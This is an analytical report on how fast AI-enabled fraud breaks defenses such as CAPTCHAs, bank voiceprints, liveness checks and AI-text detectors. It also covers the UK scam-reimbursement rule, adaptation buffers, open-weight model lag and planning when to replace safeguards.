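The reimbursement rule, which took effect in October 2024, covers authorised fraud, also known as authorised push payment (APP) scams. Payment firms must refund eligible consumers, very small businesses and charities up to £85,000 per claim, with the sending and receiving firms each liable for half. The rule is more an incentive than a check, because a bank that keeps a stale defense pays for some of its failures, whether the caller cloned a voice or was simply persuasive.

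The regulator, the PSR, commissioned Frontier Economics to evaluate the rule. Frontier used data from 19 firms that handle 95% of the relevant payments to compare the rule's first year with 2023, adjusting for seasonal swings. The value of scams fell by about 21%, or £73 million a year. The comparison includes only scams that victims reported within six months, so it is weak evidence about investment scams, which victims can take much longer to discover. That also helps explain why UK Finance's figures for 2025, which count claims when firms close them, show a rise instead.

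The rule applied to every firm at once, so there was no control group, but the pattern across firms suggests that it had an effect. The five firms that had received the most scam money relative to their size cut that rate by 52–94%, while the five that had received the least cut it by 23% at most. Firms with unusually bad records tend to improve anyway, but the worst had started with rates 25 to 40 times those of the best, a gap too large to be mainly luck.

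The evaluation cannot show which controls caused the fall. Firms most often reported monitoring payments and customers more closely and using more outside tools, along with warnings, holds and specialist staff. Some of this software learns from past fraud and could go stale as scammers change their behaviour. The number of scam payments rose again in spring and summer 2025, mainly in lower-value scams.

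Some fraud probably moved elsewhere. Losses to international APP scams, which the rule does not cover, rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Whether the policy paid for itself depends partly on how much of that £39 million rise it caused:

| Assumption | Reduction in fraud per year | Added cost to firms per year |
|---|---|---|
| No displacement | £73m | £44–56m |
| Whole international rise is displacement | £34m | £44–56m |
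| Same, but slowly reported scams also fell by 21% | £52m | £44–56m |

Frontier Economics concludes that benefits exceeded costs, and notes that fraud might have grown without the rule as AI tools improved. That is plausible, but the second row shows that the conclusion holds only if much of the international rise had other causes.

Refunds are still uneven. The PSR (2026) reports that victims got back 88% of the money lost in the first 18 months on claims within the rule's scope. Across all confirmed APP scams, the share rose from 54% to 65%. Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by 73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026) reports that the regulator planned a formal consultation for December 2026.

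### Delays, lockouts and staff time

Most of the added cost to British firms, £31–42 million a year, went on detecting and preventing fraud. Some of that pays for staff who phone customers and try to talk them out of a payment, which is slow and hard to automate.

Payment holds and account freezes can also harm honest customers. Frontier Economics heard that held payments can disrupt payrolls and property purchases, and that a frozen account had been especially hard on a customer with limited mobility who relied on online banking. Customers in Singapore complained about delays to genuine transfers, including transfers to their own accounts at other banks, according to Mondo Visione (2025).

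Device checks also lock people out. In Google's study, only 35% of owners passed a phone prompt when it appeared unexpectedly on a familiar device or network. That figure is artificially low because the experiment let owners skip the prompt after five seconds. Overall, more than 97% of users got into their accounts within a short time. The FIDO Alliance found that 93% of accounts at participating companies could use passkeys, so the other 7% needed another way to sign in.

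There is no comparable figure for payment holds. MAS's *Written Reply To Singapore Parliamentary Questions On The Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), from Singapore's financial regulator, acknowledges that "a substantial number" of flagged transactions turn out to be legitimate, but gives no figure. British firms did not give Frontier Economics comparable data on how many genuine payments they delayed, so the false positive rate of their holds is unknown.

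## How long the defenses lasted, compared

A better generator does not weaken a passkey or a payment hold, so there is no model release to time these defenses from. Defenses that judge a face, voice, picture or text do have such a date, at least in principle, and the table compares their dates. "No" under "Replaced" means the defense was still in use at the latest date on record, so its replacement lag is a minimum.

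| Defense | Capable model | First public break | Criminal use | Replaced | Time to first break | Time to criminal use | Replacement lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo's distorted word | 2001 | Sep 2002 | Not known | By 2004 | About 1 year | Not known | At most 27 months |
| reCAPTCHA's hardest text | Not known | Dec 2013 | Not known | Dec 2014 | Not known | Not known | 12 months |
| Google's audio puzzle | Not known | 2013 or earlier | Not known | No | Not known | Not known | 10+ years |
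| Google's photo grid, 71% result | Not known | Mar 2016 | Not known | No | Not known | Not known | 10 years |
| Google's photo grid, 100% result | Jan 2023 | Sep 2024 | Not known | No | 20 months | Not known | Counted above |
| Bingo puzzle | Nov 2025 | Feb 2026 | Never deployed | Never deployed | 0–3 months | None | None |
| Dot and icon puzzles | Mar 2026 | Sep 2026 | Never deployed | Never deployed | 6 months | None | None |
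| Face liveness checks | Not known | May 2022 | Attempts by 2025 | Not known | Not known | Not known | Not known |
| Deepfake detector trained on 2024 fakes | 2020–2024 | Nov 2025 | Never deployed | Never deployed | 1–6 years | None | None |
| Bank voiceprints | Jan 2023 | Feb 2023 | Not known | No | 1 month | Not known | 3+ years |
| Employees who know the caller's voice | Apr 2017 | Aug 2019 | Mar 2019 | No | 28 months | 23 months | 6.5+ years |
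| OpenAI's text classifier | Nov 2022 | Jan 2023 | Not known | Jul 2023 | 2 months | Not known | Under 6 months |
| Pangram 3.3.2 | Aug 2026 | Oct 2026 | Not known | Sep 2026 | 2 months | Not known | 0 |

The two voice rows start from different models. The row on voiceprints uses the cheap cloning service of January 2023, and the row on employees uses Lyrebird's demonstration of April 2017. In the row on employees, criminal use comes before the public break because the first public evidence was a newspaper report of a theft.

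Two of the open-ended lags rest on newer evidence of continued use. Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues (2026), in *Broken Gates*, checked the landing pages of 350,174 popular websites. They found reCAPTCHA v2, which can show the photo grid, on 8,908 of them, and Google's newer v3, which scores visitors without showing a puzzle, on 24,073. The photo grid is therefore no longer the usual choice, but many sites still use it. The real totals are higher, because many sites put these tests only on sign-up or checkout pages.

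British banks were still using voiceprints in 2026. *DRN 5929733*, Webb's ruling on a complaint against the bank first direct, links to the bank's Voice ID page. The customer had until 10 February 2026 to accept or reject the ruling. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN 6253088*, which is probably later because its case number is higher, describes voice recognition as one way Halifax verifies callers. Halifax belongs to the same group as Lloyds.

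### Faster breaks, with some doubts

Five of the times to first break are six months or less, and all five start in November 2022 or later. The only two earlier figures are about a year for Yahoo's test and 28 months for employees' recognition of voices. Defenses do seem to break sooner now, but "years" is too strong a description of the earlier period, given only those two figures. Some recent defenses also held up longer, such as the photo grid, which lasted 20 months.

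Some of the speed-up comes from how people test. Mori and Malik had to build a program for one company's puzzle, whereas researchers can now run every new model through an existing set of puzzles. They also tend to test the newest models, and developers release one every few months, so the model credited with a break will usually be only months old, even if an older one could have done the same. This may have happened with Bingo, which two older Claude models had already solved once.

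Comparing the defenses by their age when first broken avoids that problem. Yahoo's word puzzle was under two years old and Google's photo selection was 15 months old. The 27 puzzle families that Liu and colleagues published in February 2026 lasted about seven months. That September, the *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* (2026) described an agent, trained to operate phones and computers, that solved 54.5% of 319 puzzles from 15 of the families. The best general-purpose model in the same test solved 20.4%.

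UI-Venus-2's developers chose the 15 families, so their figure is not comparable with GPT-5.2's 5.9% across all 27. But if the 319 puzzles came from the published set of 519, the agent would have solved about a third of that set even if it had failed every puzzle in the other 12 families. Three ages are still too few to establish a trend, and nobody had deployed the 27 families on a real website.

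### Replacement usually takes longest

Six defenses have figures for both the time to first break and the replacement lag. The lag is clearly longer than the time to first break for the photo grid, voiceprints, employees and OpenAI's classifier. It is probably longer for Yahoo's test too, though only the maximum lag is known. Pangram is the exception, because the company had already retired the version when researchers published its failure. The result for voiceprints reverses if the count starts in 2017, since the first break then took almost six years, longer than the lag so far.

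The column on criminal use contains only one interval, 23 months, which is not enough to show how quickly criminals adopt a capable model. Criminals certainly get past CAPTCHAs. Ousat and colleagues cite an analysis of 22 groups that try stolen passwords in bulk, in which 65% of attacks used CAPTCHA-solving services, although 85% of the targets had some form of bot detection. But those services combine software with human workers, so their use can't be tied to the release of any model.

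### Strong and weak dates

The most reliable dates are the ones a defense's owner published. Google itself announced the end of distorted text. According to a notice on OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023), the tool has been unavailable since 20 July 2023, 170 days after launch. The Mozilla Foundation's *Who wrote that?* later noted that OpenAI had released no replacement, so "replaced" in this row means only "withdrawn". The minimum lags are also fairly reliable, because it is easy to see that a defense is still running.

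Several other dates come from a single demonstration or a single party's claim. For example, the voiceprint date comes from the reporter's test, the liveness-check date from a vendor's announcement, the date of the first criminal use of a cloned voice from an insurer's statement, and the Pangram date from abstracts rewritten by one model.

The dates also depend on how often an attack must succeed to count as a break. Liu and colleagues call a 50% pass rate a critical failure and want machine success close to zero. Wang and colleagues set the threshold at 40%, while Mori and Malik accepted 33%. Motoyama and colleagues thought defenders were winning against software that solved 18–30% of reCAPTCHA's puzzles. By the strictest of these standards, reCAPTCHA's text broke in December 2009, four years earlier than in the table. Its replacement lag is then under 40 days if Google's new puzzles count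 as a replacement, or five years if only the end of distorted text counts.

### Why some defenses lasted longer

In these cases, whether the owner keeps updating a defense explains replacement lag better than any other factor. Pangram's version lasted about five months because the company regularly releases new ones. Google's photo grid still gives visitors much the same task as in 2014. Updating does less to delay the first break, since Muse-Glimmer defeated a maintained detector within two months.

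A fixed detector does not always go stale quickly either. *M4* (2023) tested one trained on answers that ChatGPT wrote in March 2023, and it still recognised ChatGPT's answers to the same questions that September. *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Performance Guarantees* (2026) warns that detectors "may become outdated" as developers replace or update the models. The owner of a fixed detector risks having no replacement ready when it fails to recognise a model's text.

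A website's operators can notice a sudden change in its pass rate, but when a bank accepts a cloned voice, the call seems ordinary. The ABA Banking Journal (2026) reports that about one in 750 banking calls was flagged as potentially fraudulent. That count excludes cloned voices that nobody suspected, and without knowing how many it missed, a bank cannot calculate its recall (the share of cloned voices it catches) or tell when recall is falling.

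The best evidence that visibility matters comes from Ousat and colleagues, who tested seven commercial solving services. The services passed the puzzle-based defenses 100% of the time but passed reCAPTCHA v3, which scores signals from the whole visit rather than a single answer, only 23% of the time on average. The comparison is imperfect because the two kinds of test differ in other ways and the researchers ran both on their own websites. They also got AI agents past v3, so 23% is not an upper limit for attackers in general.

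Attackers improve faster when they can practice on a test as often as they like. Ding and colleagues measured this on their spatial puzzles by training a small model on 55,000 worked solutions from their own puzzle generator. Its success rate rose from 1.6% to 33.1%, slightly above that of Kimi K3, a model more than 250 times its size. The training also raised its scores on older kinds of CAPTCHA, from 56.4% to 73.6% on one collection and from 26.9% to 36.9% on another.

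Practice on older puzzles transferred much less well to new ones. The smaller version of UI-Venus-2 solved 47.6% of the puzzles from Liu and colleagues' 15 families, but only 3.5% of Ding and colleagues' puzzles. A new kind of puzzle can therefore stop a specialised agent for a while. But attackers who obtain a defender's automatic puzzle generator can use it to make unlimited practice material.

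Other defenses differ in how freely people can test them. A customer can try a voiceprint check on their own account, as the Lloyds reporter did. *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Performance Guarantees* comes with a public website that scores any text a visitor pastes in. The scores help honest writers worried about a false accusation, but they are also available to dishonest writers. Practising against a bank's liveness check is harder because each attempt leaves an application on file, although the 8,065 attempts at one institution suggest that this does not deter everyone.

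Whether criminals use an attack seems to depend more on how much money it can bring in than on how technically difficult it is. Thieves were apparently cloning executives' voices by 2019, but there is still no documented theft by getting past a voiceprint check, which would open only one customer's account.

These explanations came after the results, and by choosing among four factors, one could explain almost any pattern in about a dozen cases with many gaps. The effect of practice has the best support, because Ding and colleagues changed only the training and measured the same model before and after. The other three explanations are plausible, but they rest on cases that differ in many ways at once.

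### Working out when to renew a detector

A bank can turn an estimate of ageing into a schedule. If recall falls by the same number of percentage points every month, then:

months until renewal = (starting recall − minimum acceptable recall) ÷ points lost per month

If a bank wants to stay above 90%, a detector that starts at 98.7%, as Richings and colleagues' did, must lose less than 8.7 points. That detector lost 34.5 points between datasets eight months apart, an average of 4.3 a month. RINE, one of the image detectors tested on pictures from X, lost 35.4 points over 30 months, an average of 1.2 a month.

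| Points lost per month | Months until recall reaches 90% | Recall after a year without renewal |
|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 2.0 | 47% |
| 1.2 | 7.3 | 84% |

The bank would have to update the detector about six times a year at the faster rate and less than twice a year at the slower one. Each new version has to be running by the end of the interval, so if collecting fakes and retraining takes six weeks, a bank on a two-month schedule has to start about two weeks after the previous release.

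The straight line is a simplification, because at 4.3 points a month recall would reach zero in 23 months, whereas a real detector would probably level off near its false positive rate. The faster rate probably also overstates ageing, because part of the measured loss came from testing on an unfamiliar dataset. The slower rate comes from a detector that started at only 74.7%, and a better one might lose more points a month simply because it started higher. If recall instead shrank by a constant percentage each month, as in the half-life calculations, the two deadlines would be about 1.7 and 4.3 months.

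Sudden failures are a bigger problem for any fixed renewal schedule. Some text detectors kept working through many releases and then missed most of what one new model wrote. If such a failure comes at a random time, it will last an average of one month under a two-month schedule and about three and a half months under a seven-month one. Testing the detector whenever a major generator comes out would catch the failure sooner, if the bank can get access to the generator.

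The schedule also assumes that every renewal restores recall to 98.7%, which requires enough new fakes to train on.

### Benchmarks, missing cases and unfinished lags

Several dates in the table come from benchmarks, and a deployed defense can be harder or easier to beat than the version tested. *CAPTCHA Solving for Native GUI Agents* (Chen, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) reports GPT-5.4's scores on 26 types of real-world puzzle, including 27% on one type, 77% on Google's photo puzzles and 100% on another. Gemini 3 Flash scored 9% on the photo puzzles, although it had the highest average across all types of the models compared. There is therefore no single date on which CAPTCHAs broke, and a company that tested its puzzle against only one model could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

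Live websites can add checks that benchmarks leave out. Song and colleagues found that models did much worse when the solving process had to look right as well as the answer. But attackers can also use human workers, whom benchmarks exclude. The solving services' perfect scores suggest that, for puzzles alone, benchmarks of AI models understate how exposed websites are.

The table makes defenses look short-lived because it includes only those with a published break. Suppose banks adopt 100 products and researchers break 12 of them within six months. A list of published breaks would contain only those 12, and a reader might conclude that products last less than six months, even though 88 were still working after six months. The table also omits the liveness products that blocked every injection attempt in laboratory tests, since nobody has published a break of them so far.

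Famous frauds can also appear in the record twice. The ABA Banking Journal describes an employee who transferred $25 million after a call from a cloned chief financial officer. The amount and job title match the 2024 theft in Hong Kong, although other accounts of that theft describe a video conference. It is probably the same case, so it has no separate row in the table.

Lags that have not ended cause an error in the opposite direction. The four defenses with replacement dates have lags that average at most 11 months, but that average leaves out four others that were still in use three to ten years after their first break. With all eight included, the median is at least two years, and it could rise as the unfinished lags grow. The eight are a mixture of products and general methods, so the median should not be used to predict how long another defense will stay in service.

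A broken test can still deter attackers who earn very little from each success, so a long delay in replacing it is not always neglect. The seven CAPTCHA-solving services that Ousat and colleagues studied charge between $0.10 and $5 per 1,000 CAPTCHAs, and five of them charge at least $1. In 2010, customers commonly paid $2 per 1,000 and sometimes $1. The price has barely changed despite years of progress in AI, so CAPTCHAs probably deter low-value spam about as well as they did then.

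Harder CAPTCHAs can make AI attacks more expensive. Wang and colleagues estimated that each successful AI solution cost 10 to 100 times as much on their six hard types as on the ones they considered broken, although attackers can still pay people to solve them instead. A website that wants to slow down spam may be reasonable to keep a broken CAPTCHA for ten years. This doesn't hold for a voiceprint that authorises large transfers, because a successful attack is worth far more.

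## Safeguards that assume attackers lag behind defenders

AI developers also rely on attackers being behind. Several of their safeguards work only while criminals lack something that the developer, or people it trusts, already has:

- Staged release. The developer first offers a new model to a small group and watches what they do with it.
- Withholding. The developer keeps a model, or its riskiest feature, to itself.
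- Early access for defenders. Security teams get the model before the public does, so that they can find and fix weaknesses.
- A detector for the developer's own generator. OpenAI offered one two months after releasing ChatGPT.

Staged release, withholding and early access lose most of their value once another company sells something similar to any paying customer. A detector that recognises only one company's output is little use against criminals who switch to another company's generator.

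### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner calls the gap between the most advanced models and widely available ones an "adaptation buffer." While it lasts, defenders know what criminals will soon be able to do and can prepare. Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, was arguing against plans to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists indefinitely.

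Toner starts by distinguishing two goals a government may have. One is to track the most capable models in the world, which only a few companies can afford to train. The other is to keep a fixed capability, such as helping a novice hack a power grid, out of the wrong hands. The cost of training the best model keeps rising, but the cost of matching any given level of capability falls quickly once somebody has reached it. Toner writes that a task that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip within a couple of years.

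Restricting a fixed capability therefore means controlling more people and machines every year. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium. Inspectors could start with enrichment plants, but would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil naturally contains a little uranium.

Toner's examples are cyberattacks and biological weapons, but the reasoning also applies to fraud. Cloning a voice well enough to fool a colleague and solving a particular puzzle are fixed capabilities too.

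She sees two ways to lengthen a buffer. Developers can delay its end, for instance by waiting months or years before releasing a downloadable version. Better forecasts make it start earlier, because defenders can begin work before the capability exists. Much of the preparation she suggests doesn't require AI, such as training the operators of critical infrastructure and planning how to recover from a large attack.

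Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why a buffer opens and why it closes. They describe a model's performance as the result of two conversions:

performance = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(investment))

Here *f*ₕ turns dollars into computing operations, and *f*ₐ turns operations into performance. Chips get cheaper and training methods get better, so both conversions improve over time. The same performance then costs less, which the paper calls the access effect, and the same money buys more performance, which it calls the performance effect.

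By the paper's figures, the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy fell from more than $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, or about 3.8-fold a year. Multiplying the separate trends in chips and methods gives nearly the same rate, about 3.6-fold a year. Computing power per dollar doubled about every two years (1.4-fold a year), and the computing needed for a given accuracy halved every nine months (2.5-fold a year).

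Big spenders reach a new capability first, then companies with moderate budgets, then individuals. By the time individuals have it, the big spenders have usually moved on to something better, so they keep a lead they can use for defense.

That lead shrinks when performance reaches a ceiling. Pilz and colleagues give the example of software that reads handwritten digits, which passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s and has had little room to improve since. Fraud probably has many such ceilings, because a fake only has to be good enough to deceive its target. According to an item from 3 December 2026 on Epoch AI's *Our latest work* page, US adults correctly identified AI-generated images about 71% of the time when the images came from early versions of the image generator Midjourney. They did so 54% of the time, close to chance, for models released since 2025. An even better generator would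 therefore be of little extra use to a criminal trying to fool people with pictures, so withholding it would prevent little of this kind of fraud.

Training costs also matter less for fraud than in the general analysis, because fraudsters can rent or download a model. Pilz and colleagues point out that releasing a model's parameters, the numbers that make it work, lets others use it without paying to train it, and that nobody can reverse the release. Defenders' lead over fraudsters therefore usually ends when the first company with a capability sells it or gives it away.

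### What OpenAI gained by holding back Voice Engine

On 29 March 2024 OpenAI announced Voice Engine, which could recreate a person's voice from fifteen seconds of audio. *AI experts weigh the opportunities & risks of OpenAI’s Voice Engine* (Wright, 2024) reports that OpenAI limited the model to a "small-scale preview" while it studied the benefits and risks. Maginative's *OpenAI Previews Voice Engine, And Shares Perspective on Synthetic Voice Technology* reports that OpenAI also encouraged institutions to phase out voice-based authentication for sensitive information.

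| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2023 | ElevenLabs opens cheap voice cloning to the public |
| February 2023 | A reporter passes Lloyds's voice check with a clone |
| Summer 2023 | OpenAI starts showing its technology to policymakers |
| September 2023 | OpenAI uses Voice Engine for ChatGPT's spoken replies |
| March 2024 | OpenAI previews Voice Engine and advises phasing out voice authentication |
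| March 2026 | Major British banks still use voiceprints |

Similar voice cloning had been on sale for 14 months when OpenAI previewed Voice Engine. Withholding Voice Engine therefore could not delay criminals' access to cheap voice cloning, and defenders had no lead time left on that capability when the public warning came.

The delay may still have done some good. Voice Engine may have been better or easier to use than its rivals, and many ChatGPT users would never have looked for a specialist cloning service but might have misused one they were given. Any estimate of how many people the delay stopped would be a guess, because a fraudster who could not get Voice Engine could buy a substitute.

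OpenAI also used the time for research and briefings. It wrote in *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* that an early prototype had informed its safeguards, and that from summer 2023 it had shown policymakers "at the highest levels" what the technology could do. Those briefings started several months after the Lloyds test, too late to be an early warning, though a private demonstration may persuade a minister more than a news story does. ChatGPT's voice feature used only voices that OpenAI had selected, so customers got a talking assistant but not a cloning tool.

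The advice to banks was right, and they could follow it without access to the model. But major banks had still not followed it two years later, even though OpenAI's CEO had repeated the warning in 2025, so a two-year buffer would not have been long enough for them.

Voice Engine is a hard test of withholding as a safeguard, because a rival had already released a substitute. Withholding a capability that no other company has could give defenders meaningful extra time.

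### How long a buffer lasts in 2026

The best available estimate of attackers' lag comes from comparing open-weight models with closed ones. A closed model stays on its developer's computers, but anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately, so its developer cannot monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. In mid-2026 *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), compared the two kinds on hacking tasks. AISI describes the gap as preparation time for defenders.

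AISI found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June 2026, did about as well on short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older than GLM-5.2. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists estimates for other kinds of task.

| Comparison | Lag | Date | Source |
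|---|---|---|---|
| General capability | About 3 months | October 2025 | Epoch AI |
| General capability | 4 months | January to May 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Hacking | 6–10 months | January to September 2025 | AISI |
| Hacking | 4–7 months | Mid-2026 | AISI |
| Hacking | 6–7 months | October 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months | September 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Chinese models behind US ones | 7 months on average, range 4–14 | Since 2023 | Epoch AI |

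The last row compares countries, but it is relevant because many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. The trend is unclear because AISI's gap narrowed, while Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) noted that the general gap had widened slightly since October 2025.

An attacker with only a home computer has to wait a little longer. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* put the lag at a year or less for models that run on a single consumer graphics card.

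Four to seven months is therefore a reasonable planning figure for a new general capability, but it could easily be wrong for a particular fraud. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its hacking tests, and none of the comparisons in the table covers cloned voices or swapped faces. Many face-swapping programs came from makers of entertainment software, so there was no frontier model for them to lag behind. The buffer for such tools can be zero, as it was for cloned voices.

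The estimates also measure only how long open models took to match last winter's best closed models, and the next wait may be longer. In April 2026, AISI saw some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since it began testing, in the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. It does not predict when open models will repeat those jumps. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" at hacking than the strongest closed US models. The lag could still be only a few months, because fast progress can open a large gap in ability in that time.

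### The falling price of an attack

An AI capability keeps getting cheaper after it becomes available. In September 2026, Roodman and Bye estimated for Epoch AI, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had fallen 13-fold a year over five years. The cost falls fastest just after a model first reaches a score, by 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. On game-based puzzles, the rate is 7–10-fold a year.

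Suppose a defense costs an attacker $390 per success, which is what GPT-5.2 spent for each new puzzle it solved (a cheaper model managed it for 46 cents). If nothing else changed, the cost would fall as follows:

| Rate of fall | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 4.7-fold a year | $83 | $18 |
| 7-fold a year | $56 | $8 |
| 13-fold a year | $30 | $2.30 |

The defense stops deterring people once an attack costs less than it brings in. If *C* is the cost per success, *V* is what a success is worth and *r* is the yearly fall, then:

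months of protection = 12 × ln(*C* ÷ *V*) ÷ ln(*r*)

A defense that costs $390 to defeat and protects something worth $50 would last about 10 months at the 13-fold rate and 16 months at the 4.7-fold rate. This time grows only with the logarithm of the attack's cost, so a redesign that made each attack ten times as expensive would add only about 11 months at the 13-fold rate.

Other estimates of how quickly costs fall vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier work in which the cost of solving maths problems fell 24.5-fold a year for one set and 3.2-fold for another. At those rates, $390 would fall to $16 or $121 after a year. AISI's comparison is at the fast end. On hacking tasks that both models solved every time, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, while DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model released five months later, cost $0.28.

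Roodman and Bye call benchmarks an imperfect proxy for real costs. A reader of their article, Nils Lehr, asked how much of the fall in price comes from AI companies selling at a loss. An attacker benefits from a subsidised price as much as from a real saving, but the price could rise again if the subsidies ended.

Fraudsters also have costs that don't fall as AI gets cheaper, such as moving stolen money and avoiding arrest. The calculation therefore suits CAPTCHAs, where running the solver can be most of the expense. It matters much less for a fraud like the Fideuram one, where the sum at stake was far larger than the cost of any model.

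### When replacement takes longer than the buffer

Among the defenses with usable dates, the median replacement lag was at least two years, several times the current buffer. The lag and the buffer have different starting points. The lag runs from the first public break, but an institution could start work earlier, on the day a capability first appears at the frontier. The table assumes that it does, and that criminals attack as soon as the capability spreads.

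| Time needed to replace the defense | Exposed after a 6-month buffer | Exposed after a 12-month buffer |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | None | None |
| 9 months | 3 months | None |
| 24 months | 18 months | 12 months |
| Never starts | No end date | No end date |

Doubling the buffer removes all of the risk for an institution that needs nine months to act, and a third of the risk for one that needs two years. It makes no difference for an institution that already acts within five months, and it only delays the problem for one that never acts.

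Replacing a safeguard may not have to take as long as it has in the past, because past lags include years in which nobody was trying. Google replaced distorted text within 12 months of its own researchers' result. If a bank treated the first demonstration of a capability as a deadline, it could probably act faster than the past average.

OpenAI Foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* observes that many large companies can spend heavily on securing their own systems, while less well-resourced organisations will find this much harder. The same early warning may therefore protect a national bank but leave a small charity exposed.

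A security fix doesn't protect users until they install it. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but had not yet shipped them to users, who were still exposed.

### Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more

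Defenders also get better models, often before attackers do. Pilz and colleagues expect large developers to use their lead to build defensive tools, such as software that finds security flaws before weaker models can exploit them. Toner thinks this can partly work in some cases. It should work best in cybersecurity, where fixing a flaw stops every later attacker from using it.

Fraud has no equivalent of that repair. A better model cannot remove people's tendency to trust a familiar voice, and a detector can only use traces that the fake still contains. Better models could help a bank in other ways, such as questioning suspicious applicants or reviewing more payments, but a lead in AI is probably worth less against fraud than against hacking.

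The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported both sides of the argument over open models. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Its chief, Clem Delangue, argued that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. A critic called that overstated because a hospital cannot change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware crew does.

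Defenders also see more data than attackers. A bank sees every application and payment it handles, while fraudsters mostly see the results of their own attempts. The extra data helps most with payments, because customers who lose money usually complain and the bank learns which transfers were fraudulent. It helps less with fake applicants, whom banks often find only when they review old files.

Temporarily delaying a capability's spread can also reduce total harm, but only if it doesn't postpone the replacement of the weak check by just as long. Suppose that thefts cost £1 million a month from the day the capability spreads until banks replace the check. If banks have already fixed the replacement date, a six-month delay saves £6 million. If they start work only after the first thefts, the thefts begin and end six months later and the total loss is the same. The voiceprint record looks more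 like the second case, since even a published break did not lead to prompt replacement.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that how fast AI transforms society depends more on human and organisational change than on AI capability. This limits criminals too, which may help explain why nobody has documented a theft through a bank's voiceprint check. But a small gang doesn't have to follow procurement rules or accommodate elderly customers, so slow organisational change probably holds defenders back more.

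Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, and they call resilience the most neglected defense. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) similarly argued for adaptation alongside limits on what models can do. In banking, resilience would include passkeys, payment holds and refunds, none of which require the bank to recognise a fake. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can gain valuable time, but object to preserving the status quo for its own sake. Their article introduces a new research organisation and its agenda, so it presents a position with few measurements. The long delays in replacing voiceprints and CAPTCHAs support its point about slow institutions.

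### Rare attacks with grave consequences

A bank can tolerate some fraud getting past its defenses because frauds are frequent and mostly small. It can set money aside for losses, refund customers and improve its checks as it learns. By contrast, as Toner accepts, a single successful biological attack could kill thousands or even millions of people.

If each attempt has an independent probability *p* of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

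1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A safeguard that stops 99% of attempts lets through one in 100 on average. At a bank, that might mean one fraudulent account, but if the attempts involved a weapon, 100 of them would bring a 63% chance of at least one catastrophe. If a delay halved the number of attempts before better defenses arrived, the chance would fall to 39%. A few months' delay can therefore matter a lot for a dangerous biological capability, even if it would hardly matter for voice cloning.

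Defenders also can't learn about rare attacks by counting them. A bank sees thousands of fraud attempts and, if it looks, can tell from them that a security check is failing. For biological weapons, the evidence has to come from deliberate tests, such as the uplift trials Toner welcomes, in which researchers measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task.

Some capabilities may also favour attackers no matter how good the defenders' models are. Pilz and colleagues suggest that even defenders with a very capable protein model might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. They want governments to respond early to such capabilities and prepare ways to restrict their spread.

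Restrictions impose large burdens, however. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* notes that nuclear controls have required an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Those controls were at least somewhat enforceable because a nuclear weapon needs enriched uranium, whereas a model is a set of files that people can copy.

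The record on fraud is therefore better evidence of how long withholding can last than of whether it is worth trying. Toner doubts that buffers would be enough if several new threats arrived within a few years, or if a new technique suddenly made already public models much more dangerous.

### An expiry date, a test and a replacement

An organisation that relies on a safeguard because attackers lag behind should state how long it expects the lag to last, which test would show that it has ended, and what will replace the safeguard then.

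A safeguard's expected life should be stated as a range, along with the assumption behind it. A developer that withholds a model might write "four to seven months, or until another company sells something comparable". Under the second condition, the protection from withholding Voice Engine would have expired before the model was previewed.

The owner should fix the test and its pass mark in advance, to avoid the temptation to change the mark when a product starts to fail, and repeat the test whenever a major generator comes out. The test should cover the strongest models and also cheap and downloadable ones, which criminals may prefer. Such a test can be simple. In its image survey, Epoch AI asks people the same question about each generation of images, and the fall from 71% to 54% shows that a human check has stopped working.

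A replacement is ready when the owner has tested it and can install it before the old defense is likely to fail. If a puzzle is expected to last 10 to 16 months and its replacement takes nine months to introduce, work on the replacement has to start within a month of the original puzzle's launch.

| | Voiceprint for phone banking | Puzzle that costs $390 to beat and protects $50 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected life | Over since cheap cloning went on sale | 10–16 months |
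| Test | Try cloned voices of volunteers after each major release | Run new low-cost models on the puzzle every few months |
| Replacement | Approval on a registered phone | A new kind of puzzle, or a score based on the whole visit |
| If the test fails early | Stop authorising large transfers by voice | Limit what a new account can do |

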